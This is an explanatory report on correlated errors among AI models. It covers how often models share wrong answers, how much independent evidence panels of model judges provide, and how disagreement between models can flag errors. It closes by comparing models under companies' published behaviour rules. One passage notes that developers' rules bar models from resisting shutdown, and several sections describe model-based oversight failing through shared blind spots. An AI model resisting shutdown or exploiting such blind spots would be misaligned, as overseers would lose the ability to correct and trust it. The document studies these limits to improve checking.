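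There is little evidence on which cause matters most. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and a preliminary analysis in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens this tendency. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of three small models became slightly less alike after extra training on which of two answers is better. That training was very short, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of months of such training.

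Some shared errors come from the test itself. If the answer key is wrong, models that all give the right answer will all be marked wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong keys pass from one set of test questions to others that reuse them. However, wrong keys probably don't explain most of the overlap in models' errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

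### Measures of shared error

Researchers measure shared error in several ways, and an invented example shows how the measures differ. Two models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 12 questions, and on nine of those they choose the same wrong option. At least one model is therefore wrong on 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 questions.

When both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer in 9 of 12 cases, or 75%. If they chose among the three wrong options at random, they would agree 33% of the time. This rate doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

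Error correlation measures exactly that. If the models are wrong with probabilities *p* and *q*, and both are wrong with probability *b*, it is

ρ = (*b* − *pq*) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*))

In the example this is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.5. The value would be 0 if the models failed independently and 1 if they failed on exactly the same questions. It doesn't account for which wrong answer each model gives, but that doesn't matter when only one wrong answer is possible, as when a certificate library either accepts or rejects a certificate.

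*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) combines the two in a measure called correlated wrong-answer agreement. This is the share of cases with at least one wrong answer in which both models chose the same wrong answer, here 9 ÷ 28, or 32%. A tester comparing the two models would see agreement on those nine questions and miss the errors.

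Tieman and Markou also correct the figure for chance. If models with these error rates failed independently, both would be wrong in 0.04 ÷ 0.36, or 11%, of such cases. The correction multiplies this by how often other models' wrong answers match on the same questions. If they match half the time, the expected agreement is 5.6%, and the corrected score is (0.321 − 0.056) ÷ (1 − 0.056) = 0.28. The correction therefore counts agreement as chance when every model tends to choose the same wrong option. A tester comparing models would still miss those errors, so the uncorrected figure is the better guide to what testing would miss.

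### Results from hundreds of models

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. The models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, date from 2024 or earlier.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
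|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but accuracy mattered more on Helm. According to the study's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The figure was about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Comparing better models therefore reveals a smaller share of their mistakes, although they make fewer of them.

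Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A tester can't rely on names to tell whether two models share an origin, and the same is true of protocol libraries.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake.

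In their third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 résumé-job pairs. Each model's error was its rating minus a person's, and the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Spiro similarly compared errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its estimate minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

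Both figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because the calculation subtracts the same number from every model's answer. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question, give or take a few points at random, will both be about 50 points too low whenever the event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated, although neither knows anything about the events. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

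### How many votes a panel is worth

Error correlation can be turned into a number of independent votes. Suppose a panel has *n* equally accurate models, and every pair has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the models were independent. The panel therefore provides as much information about that average as a smaller number of independent models:

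effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Every model counts in full when ρ = 0, and the whole panel counts as one model when ρ = 1. For any ρ above 0, the panel never counts as more than 1/ρ models, however many are added.

Hossain and colleagues applied this formula to judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. Their main panel of ten judges used five small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini), each with two prompts. The average error correlation was 0.206, so the ten counted as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. Even a thousand such judges would count as fewer than five.

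They also compared panels on the same 400 pairs of answers, including one panel of models from 2026:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

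The three models from different companies made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if they were independent, so they counted as fewer than one and a half votes. They still gave the most accurate majority. Effective votes measure how much the opinions overlap, so a panel can score highly because its weaker members make mistakes of their own. (The ten small judges do worse together than alone partly because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong.)

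An average correlation can also hide a group of models that fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated such a group by changing some of the reference answers. The measured correlation fell, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions became less reliable.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. Ten people would have counted as roughly four to six independent votes on the same kind of question.

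The answer key was people's majority view, so a model could be marked wrong for a defensible answer to an ambiguous question. But on the questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel still counted as only 2.67 votes.

### Choosing models that differ

Picking models from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors less than one might expect. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with only the best model from each company counted as just 1.93 votes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

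Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide in how models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok, and measured how much two models' answers had in common by compressing them together. A compression program can store two texts in less space if they share patterns. The researchers removed the effect of how often each character occurs, so the remaining similarity reflected the order of the text.

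Pairs of models whose writing differed more in this sense shared fewer errors on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The average corrected score fell from 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 among the least similar fifth. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors between models of similar ability. The result could help a tester choose a panel before reference answers exist, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether panels chosen this way do better.

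### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows how shared errors affect a vote. Fifteen models, from recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to the much older Command R, answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random choice among three wrong options would give at least a third.

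A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. That was better than 11 of the models and well above the average of about 75%, but below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. This is true compared with the best model, but someone who doesn't know which model is best for a subject would gain from the vote.

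At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks for Manrique and colleagues' claim that the panel collectively knows the answer.

Comparing the models' answers would have caught nearly all the errors in this test. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so they agreed on a wrong answer at most five times. Some of those five may be faults in the test, since one question relied on a document the models did not receive and another was ambiguous. But the models disagreed on at least 205 questions, two-thirds of the test, and each would need further checking.

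### A model that agrees with itself

Asking one model the same question several times takes less work than assembling a panel of different models. Models choose their words partly at random, so the answers can vary, and many systems treat agreement among them as a sign of confidence. In differential testing, this would be like comparing eight runs of the same library, which can all repeat the same bug.

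*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical system of this kind, which uses a single small model, Qwen3-8B, to produce eight candidate answers to each exam question. On the MedQA question set, all eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. When the candidates disagreed, the system looked up documents and tried again until they agreed. Of the answers that took four rounds to settle, 58% were wrong, no doubt partly because these questions were harder.

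The researchers then challenged each unanimous answer. The model wrote search queries for evidence against the answer, the system retrieved documents, and the model answered eight more times with those documents and an instruction to play devil's advocate. Across three sets of questions, this overturned between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers and between 3.3% and 5.5% of the right ones. The instruction alone overturned none of the 746 MedQA answers, so the changes depended on the documents. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers much more readily, abandoning 54.2% of its wrong answers in one test but as many as 28.3% of its right ones in another.

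An overturned answer is a warning sign but far from proof of an error. On MedQA, the same documents with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. Because right answers were much more common, that comes to about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. About a third of the overturned answers were wrong, compared with 13% of all unanimous answers. Most of the wrong answers were not overturned.

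Larger models can also be consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined GPT-4.1's answers to difficult science questions, each asked 50 times. For 77% of the questions, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Some of this consistency came from the order of the options, because shuffling them often changed the model's preferred answer.

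In a smaller check with newer models from another company, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as often as chance predicts. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the overlap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 and could have been due to chance.

### When agreement raises the odds of being right

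None of this makes agreement worthless. If two models agree, the probability that they are right is

P(both right) ÷ (P(both right) + P(same wrong answer))

In the invented example, both models are right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine, so when they agree, they are right 72 ÷ 81 = 89% of the time. One model alone is right 80% of the time, while independent models with the same accuracy would be right 98% of the time when they agree.

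Real panels show the same pattern. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. If the models had erred independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. The actual error rate was 9.1%, several hundred times higher. In the Colombian test, the published counts imply that unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time, and that the majority was right on about 79% of the questions where the models disagreed.

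Agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that a vote can then succeed even if each answer is more likely wrong than right, because the wrong answers tend to differ from each other. The same effect helped Yang and colleagues when they compared C compilers. But different models can still give the same wrong answer, and a single model asked repeatedly often does.

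Agreement between AI models is worth least on questions that are too hard for them. Wang and colleagues also tested their medical system on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions, where the system did little better than guessing. Its eight answers still agreed at once on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

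## Using disagreement between AI models to find wrong answers

If two AI models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, as with two libraries that disagree about a certificate. A user can therefore check only the answers on which the models differ. Questions about how a model should behave often have no single right answer, so a difference there need not be a mistake.

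### The two rates of an alarm

Disagreement between models is a useful alarm if it flags a large share of errors and few of the alarms are false. What counts as false depends on the purpose. Suppose someone relies on Model A and uses Model B only to check it. If the two disagree because B made a mistake, the alarm is false for that person, even though it revealed an error.

In this invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 60 questions, and on 36 of those (60%) they give the same wrong answer.

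| Model A | Model B | Questions | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 860 | none |
| wrong | right | 40 | correct |
| right | wrong | 40 | false |
| wrong | wrong, with a different answer | 24 | correct |
| wrong | wrong, with the same answer | 36 | none |

The models disagree on 104 of the 1,000 answers. These disagreements include 64% of A's errors, but A is right in 40 of the 104 cases (38%). The models agree on the other 896 answers, of which 36 (4%) are wrong. If somebody checks every disagreement and always finds the right answer, the error rate falls from 10% to 3.6%, with 104 checks instead of 1,000.

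If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only 10 questions and would give the same wrong answer on six of them. The comparison would then flag 94% of A's errors. It would flag 184 questions in total, and 90 of these (49%) would be false alarms, because B's mistakes would more often be on questions that A got right.

A weak second model is a poor check on the first. Suppose A gets 100 questions wrong and B gets 300 wrong, including 80 of the same questions. On 48 of those 80, B gives the same wrong answer as A. The models then disagree on 272 questions, which include only 52 of A's 100 errors. A is right on the other 220, which are 81% of the disagreements.

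Real models can also do worse than the first example. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen judged whether short written answers reached a pass mark. The three disagreed on 155 answers and were all wrong on another 89. These counts imply that comparing the models flagged 65 of GPT's 154 mistakes (42%), and that GPT was right in 58% of the disagreements. As with certificate verdicts, two wrong answers to the same pass-or-fail question always match.

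### Measuring a second model's surprise

To compare answers, Model B has to write one of its own, which can be slow and expensive. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tried having B only read A's answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers took the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ that B gave to the *t* tokens of A's answer and calculated

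cross-model perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(−1/*t*)

If a two-token answer has a probability of 0.5 for each token, its perplexity is 2. If the second token's probability is 0.005 instead, the perplexity rises to 20. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B gave that token a low probability.

Cross-model entropy uses the same reading but measures how widely B spreads its probabilities at each position, regardless of which token A produced. It is high when B is uncertain about the next token.

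Both measures are scores, so the user has to choose a threshold for the alarm. A lower threshold flags more errors but also more right answers. Gorbett and Jana therefore report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The table gives averages over pairs in which B was clearly the more accurate model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

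| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with a source text | TriviaQA alone | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask B whether A's answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Compare A's and B's answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Compare ten answers from A | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

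Simply comparing the two models' answers worked better than perplexity on every test, though only slightly better on MMLU. The gap was much larger on arithmetic, where a long solution can look mostly sensible despite one wrong step, but the final numbers either match or don't. Perplexity takes less compute, because B can process an existing answer in a single pass but needs a separate step for every token it writes. Asking B directly whether an answer was right was barely better than chance on three of the four tests.

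Like any comparison, perplexity fails when B makes the same mistake as A. When Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, the average perplexity was nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in the other cases. But when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, so right answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones. The two models were almost equally accurate on that test, and Gorbett and Jana think they had many of the same gaps in knowledge. Equal ability didn't prevent good results on MMLU, where some of the best came from pairs of similar size from different developers. The largest models in these tests had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models.

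### Letting a panel choose the answer

A panel can also choose between answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then solved the problem once each, without seeing those solutions or one another's work. Each of the 12 received a score:

votes(*y*) = number of panel members whose own answer matches *y*

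The solution with the most votes won, and ties went to the answer that Qwen had given most often. Liu compared this jury with four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions, mostly in mathematics. MATH-500 and the two AIME sets test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method chose a right answer.

| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
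|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's most frequent answer | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Best trained verifier on that test | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| Jury | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Perfect choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

The jury clearly beat three of the four verifiers on MATH-500, but its leads over the strongest one there and over the best verifier on GPQA could be due to chance. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The case for a jury is strongest in subjects where nobody has trained a good verifier, as long as the panel's members are about equally good and give different wrong answers. Liu concedes that a vote does not beat the best member of a very uneven panel.

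Some of the gain also came from using more capable models. On AIME 2024, a vote among the four models' own answers was right 70% of the time, far more often than Qwen's most frequent answer was. When Liu matched panels for accuracy, mixing models still added 12.5 to 16.7 points there, but almost nothing on AIME 2025 or GPQA.

Errors that the whole panel shares cause no alarm. Liu estimates how common they are from the models' average accuracy *a*, their error correlation ρ, and the probability *s* that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. With *k* = 1/ρ − 1, a panel of *M* models all give the same wrong answer with probability

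*s*^*M* × [(1 − *a*)*k* ÷ *k*] × [((1 − *a*)*k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 1)] × … × [((1 − *a*)*k* + *M* − 1) ÷ (*k* + *M* − 1)]

The first factor is the chance that the models all choose the popular wrong answer when they are all wrong, and the rest is the chance that they are all wrong. In the first invented example, *a* is 0.9, ρ is 0.556 and *k* is 0.8. The models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint errors, so *s*² is 0.6. For two models, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.036, as in the table. For four such models, the result is 0.013, so comparing all four would flag 87% of A's errors instead of 64%. About 49% of the alarms would be false, up from 38%.

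The formula needs inputs from a few hundred questions with reference answers. Across seven tests, its estimates of the shared errors were off by 0.9 percentage points on average.

Liu also reports how often all four models agreed and how often their unanimous answers were right. The alarm rates below follow from those figures. An alarm is any case where the models were not unanimous, and an error is a wrong answer from the panel as a whole. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

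| Test | Questions | Alarms | Errors flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 86 | about 50% | about 79% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 75 | 91% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 520 | 74% | 23% |
| GPQA | 198 | 172 | 95% | 31% |

The 95% for GPQA is less impressive because the alarm went off on 87% of the questions. On MATH-500, 75 checks would have found 20 of the panel's 22 errors. Liu also tried starting with two models and calling the other two only if the first two disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four.

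### Review by a second model

A report or a long piece of code has no single answer to compare, but a second model can read it and list the errors it finds. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and scripts for talks), each with five planted errors. The reviewers were the same Claude model in a new session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

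In the main comparison, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors rather than from combining different models. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, compared with 56 for a single Claude review. On the 29 pieces for which all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

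Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, including 35 that both found. If their successes had been independent, they would have found about 96 together, with about 24 in common. Both models missed the other 65 errors, more than would be expected if their successes were independent.

About 71% of the findings in an average GPT-5.4 review counted as false alarms because they matched no planted error, though some may have been real, unplanted faults. Song attributed 9.4% of the false findings from all the outside reviewers to the reviewer's own training, most often because the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the run used for the main comparison.

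Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker reviewer, did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session. The best reviewer also depended on the material, since Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on code but much worse on tutorials.

Repeating the same review is a poor substitute for a different kind of check. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated the error rate among answers that pass several checks in a row. Suppose half the initial answers are wrong, and each check passes every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, 4.7% would be wrong, because the errors that survive the early checks are mostly ones that this kind of checker tends to miss.

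If 10% of the errors in this example are ones the checker can never catch, one in 11 accepted answers remains wrong even after unlimited checks. Han recommends changing the model family, the evidence or the type of check instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

### Running generated programs on the same inputs

Programs are easier to compare than reports because a tester can run them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, applied differential testing and fuzzing to code written by AI. Their system, DiffCodeGen, works as follows:

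1. A model writes 18 programs for the same task.
2. A fuzzer spends a minute on one of them and saves inputs that exercise new code.
3. The system runs all 18 programs on those inputs. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which their results differ.
4. It sorts the programs into two groups by distance, and from the larger group it returns the program closest to the others.

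Suppose three of five programs always agree, a fourth differs from them on 5% of the inputs, and a fifth differs from all the others on 80%. The system puts the fifth in a group by itself and returns one of the three that agree.

On a set of programming contest problems, this raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 40.9% to 54.4% and GPT-5 nano's from 88.5% to 91.2%. The choice needs no further calls to a model. With GPT-4o mini, the whole process took 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for a rival method that uses a model to generate test inputs. Most of the benefit comes from the first few programs: GPT-4.1 nano scored 47.4% with one program, 51.9% with four and 54.4% with 18.

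All the programs come from one model, so the method removes occasional slips well but can't remove a misunderstanding that most of the programs share. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that an ambiguous task can also make the majority wrong. The fuzzer doesn't use the task description, so it may try inputs that the task rules out, and two correct programs can differ on those inputs.

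Liu ran a similar comparison on programs from four different models. The chosen program passed the final tests 95.2% of the time when all four behaved alike and 52.9% of the time when they did not. Failures were rare, however. Based on the counts, disagreement seems to have flagged only eight of the 15 failures, and nine of the 17 disagreements seem to have been false alarms.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

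When models disagree, one way to choose an answer is to let them vote. Chen (2026) examined the limits of voting in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, then neither voting nor a program that picks which model to trust can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions.

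On 330 questions from MATH-500, all 67 models failed the same 17, so β, the share that every model failed, was 5.2%, and choosing among their answers could reach at most 94.8% accuracy. The best single model got 83.6% right. In theory, a perfect choice would add 11 points, but choosing well is difficult. Chen tested four programs that tried to predict the best model for each question, using a pool of 15 models on easier tests. None reliably beat always using the best single model. On a harder test, majority votes among three of those models were on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three.

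Error correlation between pairs of models can't reveal β. Imagine two panels of three models that each answer four questions:

| Question | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every error correlation is 0. But β is 25% in panel 1 and 0 in panel 2. On MATH-500, a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of the questions, less than half the true share. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 17 failures.

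Question format also affects how often all the models fail. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model answered every question correctly when options were given, but all the models failed on ten questions without them. As in the Colombian law test, lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference.

The ceiling applies to choosing between the models' answers, but not to using their disagreement to detect errors. In the first invented example, both models are wrong on 6% of the questions, so choosing between their answers can't be right more than 94% of the time. But on 2.4% of the questions their wrong answers differ, so comparing them still reveals an error.

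### Answers in free text

An ordinary program can compare option letters, numbers and the outputs of code, though it may still misread a model's reply. Chen's first grading program looked for the first letter in each reply, which made the measured accuracy of one wordy model, Llama-4-Maverick, wrong by 26 percentage points. Liu's panel gave unanimous but apparently wrong answers to six GPQA questions. Two of those answers were right but in a form that the grader did not recognise. On a third question, the models gave an energy per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram.

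When answers are sentences, another model usually has to judge whether they mean the same thing, and its mistakes affect both alarm rates. Suppose a judge in the first invented example is wrong 5% of the time. Most answers agree, so even this small error rate adds many false alarms, about 43 of them from pairs of matching right answers that the judge marks as different. The share of alarms that are false rises from 38% to 56%, while the share of A's errors that the comparison flags barely changes, from 64% to 63%.

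*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measured how much different models' answers differed in meaning, and found that this worked better than comparing one model's answers with each other. The measure works less well for questions with several correct answers. For example, if the question is to name a city in France, one model may answer Paris and another Lyon, and both are right.

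Tasks that need interpretation are harder still. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why school students were struggling in 100 mathematics tutoring cases. The study measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnosis that human raters had settled on. The models' majority vote scored 0.57 with that diagnosis, below the best single model. Two human raters working separately had agreed with each other less than the models did, so a user who judged by consistency alone would have trusted the models more than the people.

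### What has to follow an alarm

Disagreement between models flags an answer to check but doesn't supply the right one. The check should not rely on another model's opinion, because that model may share the mistake. A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof, provided someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original question. Code can be checked by running tests, and a scientific prediction by doing an experiment.

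When models disagree on a question of fact, the source settles it. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to agree on the state of invented business records. The researchers assigned the true values at random, so no model could know them from its training. Their verification step read the record and wrote in its value directly, without asking a model to approve it.

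Looking something up can still produce false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested systems that detect invented references by searching several databases. A rule that flagged a reference whenever any one database lacked it flagged 72.9% of the genuine references. Requiring the databases to agree that the reference was missing cut this to 4.9%, but missed more of the faulty ones. One tool compensated by also looking for records that contradicted the reference. It caught 82% of the faulty references and flagged 5.1% of the genuine ones.

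Some disagreements need human review. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to look for mistakes in the answer key of a test about images. On 134 of 1,500 questions, all the readable answers agreed with one another but not with the key. Either the key or the models could be wrong, because when two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. The study therefore lists these questions for people to review. People also make mistakes. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites an examination of 201 systematic reviews of medical research, in which 66.8% of the meta-analyses contained at least one error in copying data from the original studies.

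Checking the alarms can't show how many errors remain among the answers the models agree on. To estimate that, someone has to check a random sample of those answers as well. In the first invented example, a sample of 100 would contain about four errors.

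## Comparing how AI models behave when they follow different rules

Users may want an AI model to refuse a dangerous request, admit that it is unsure, or stop when told to. A tester can compare models on this behavior by giving them all the same request, but a difference between models is harder to interpret than one between two TLS libraries. The libraries' developers all work from RFC 5280, while each AI company writes its own rules, so two models may behave differently because their developers wanted them to.

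### Three sets of published rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an earlier version as built around a five-level chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

Anthropic wrote *Claude’s Constitution* mainly for Claude itself, and concedes in it that the model's behaviour may not always match the text. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company moved away from a simple list of rules. This leaves more to the model's judgement, so its behaviour can differ more while staying within what the text permits.

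Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

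Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all want a model to comply if the person in charge of a long task tells it to stop halfway through and shut down. Todd Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft bars models from resisting shutdown. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, although Claude may object openly. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec list evading shutdown among the goals that a model must not pursue. If one company's model stopped and another's carried on, the model that carried on would be breaking its own developer's rules.

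Suppose a user asks a model, "Are you conscious?" Nolan reports that Anthropic leaves open whether Claude might have consciousness or moral status, and OpenAI's 2025 rules also instructed models to treat the question as unsettled. Suleyman argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reported in October 2026. If Microsoft's final code reflects that view, its models will answer no, while Claude will say that nobody knows. Both would be following their rules, so the difference would show only that the companies disagree.

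### Requests that force a choice

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreements between models to look for faults in the written rules. They prepared their requests as follows:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
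2. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values.
3. The model wrote two more versions of the request, each from a user who leaned strongly towards one of the values.
4. The researchers removed the cases in which the writing model had refused or had not finished.

More than 410,000 requests remained. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third of them, because each model tends towards its own style and topics. In one request, a user who is meeting the board in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. A model answering this request must either comply or say that the saving is uncertain.

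Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The companies have since released successors to all of them.

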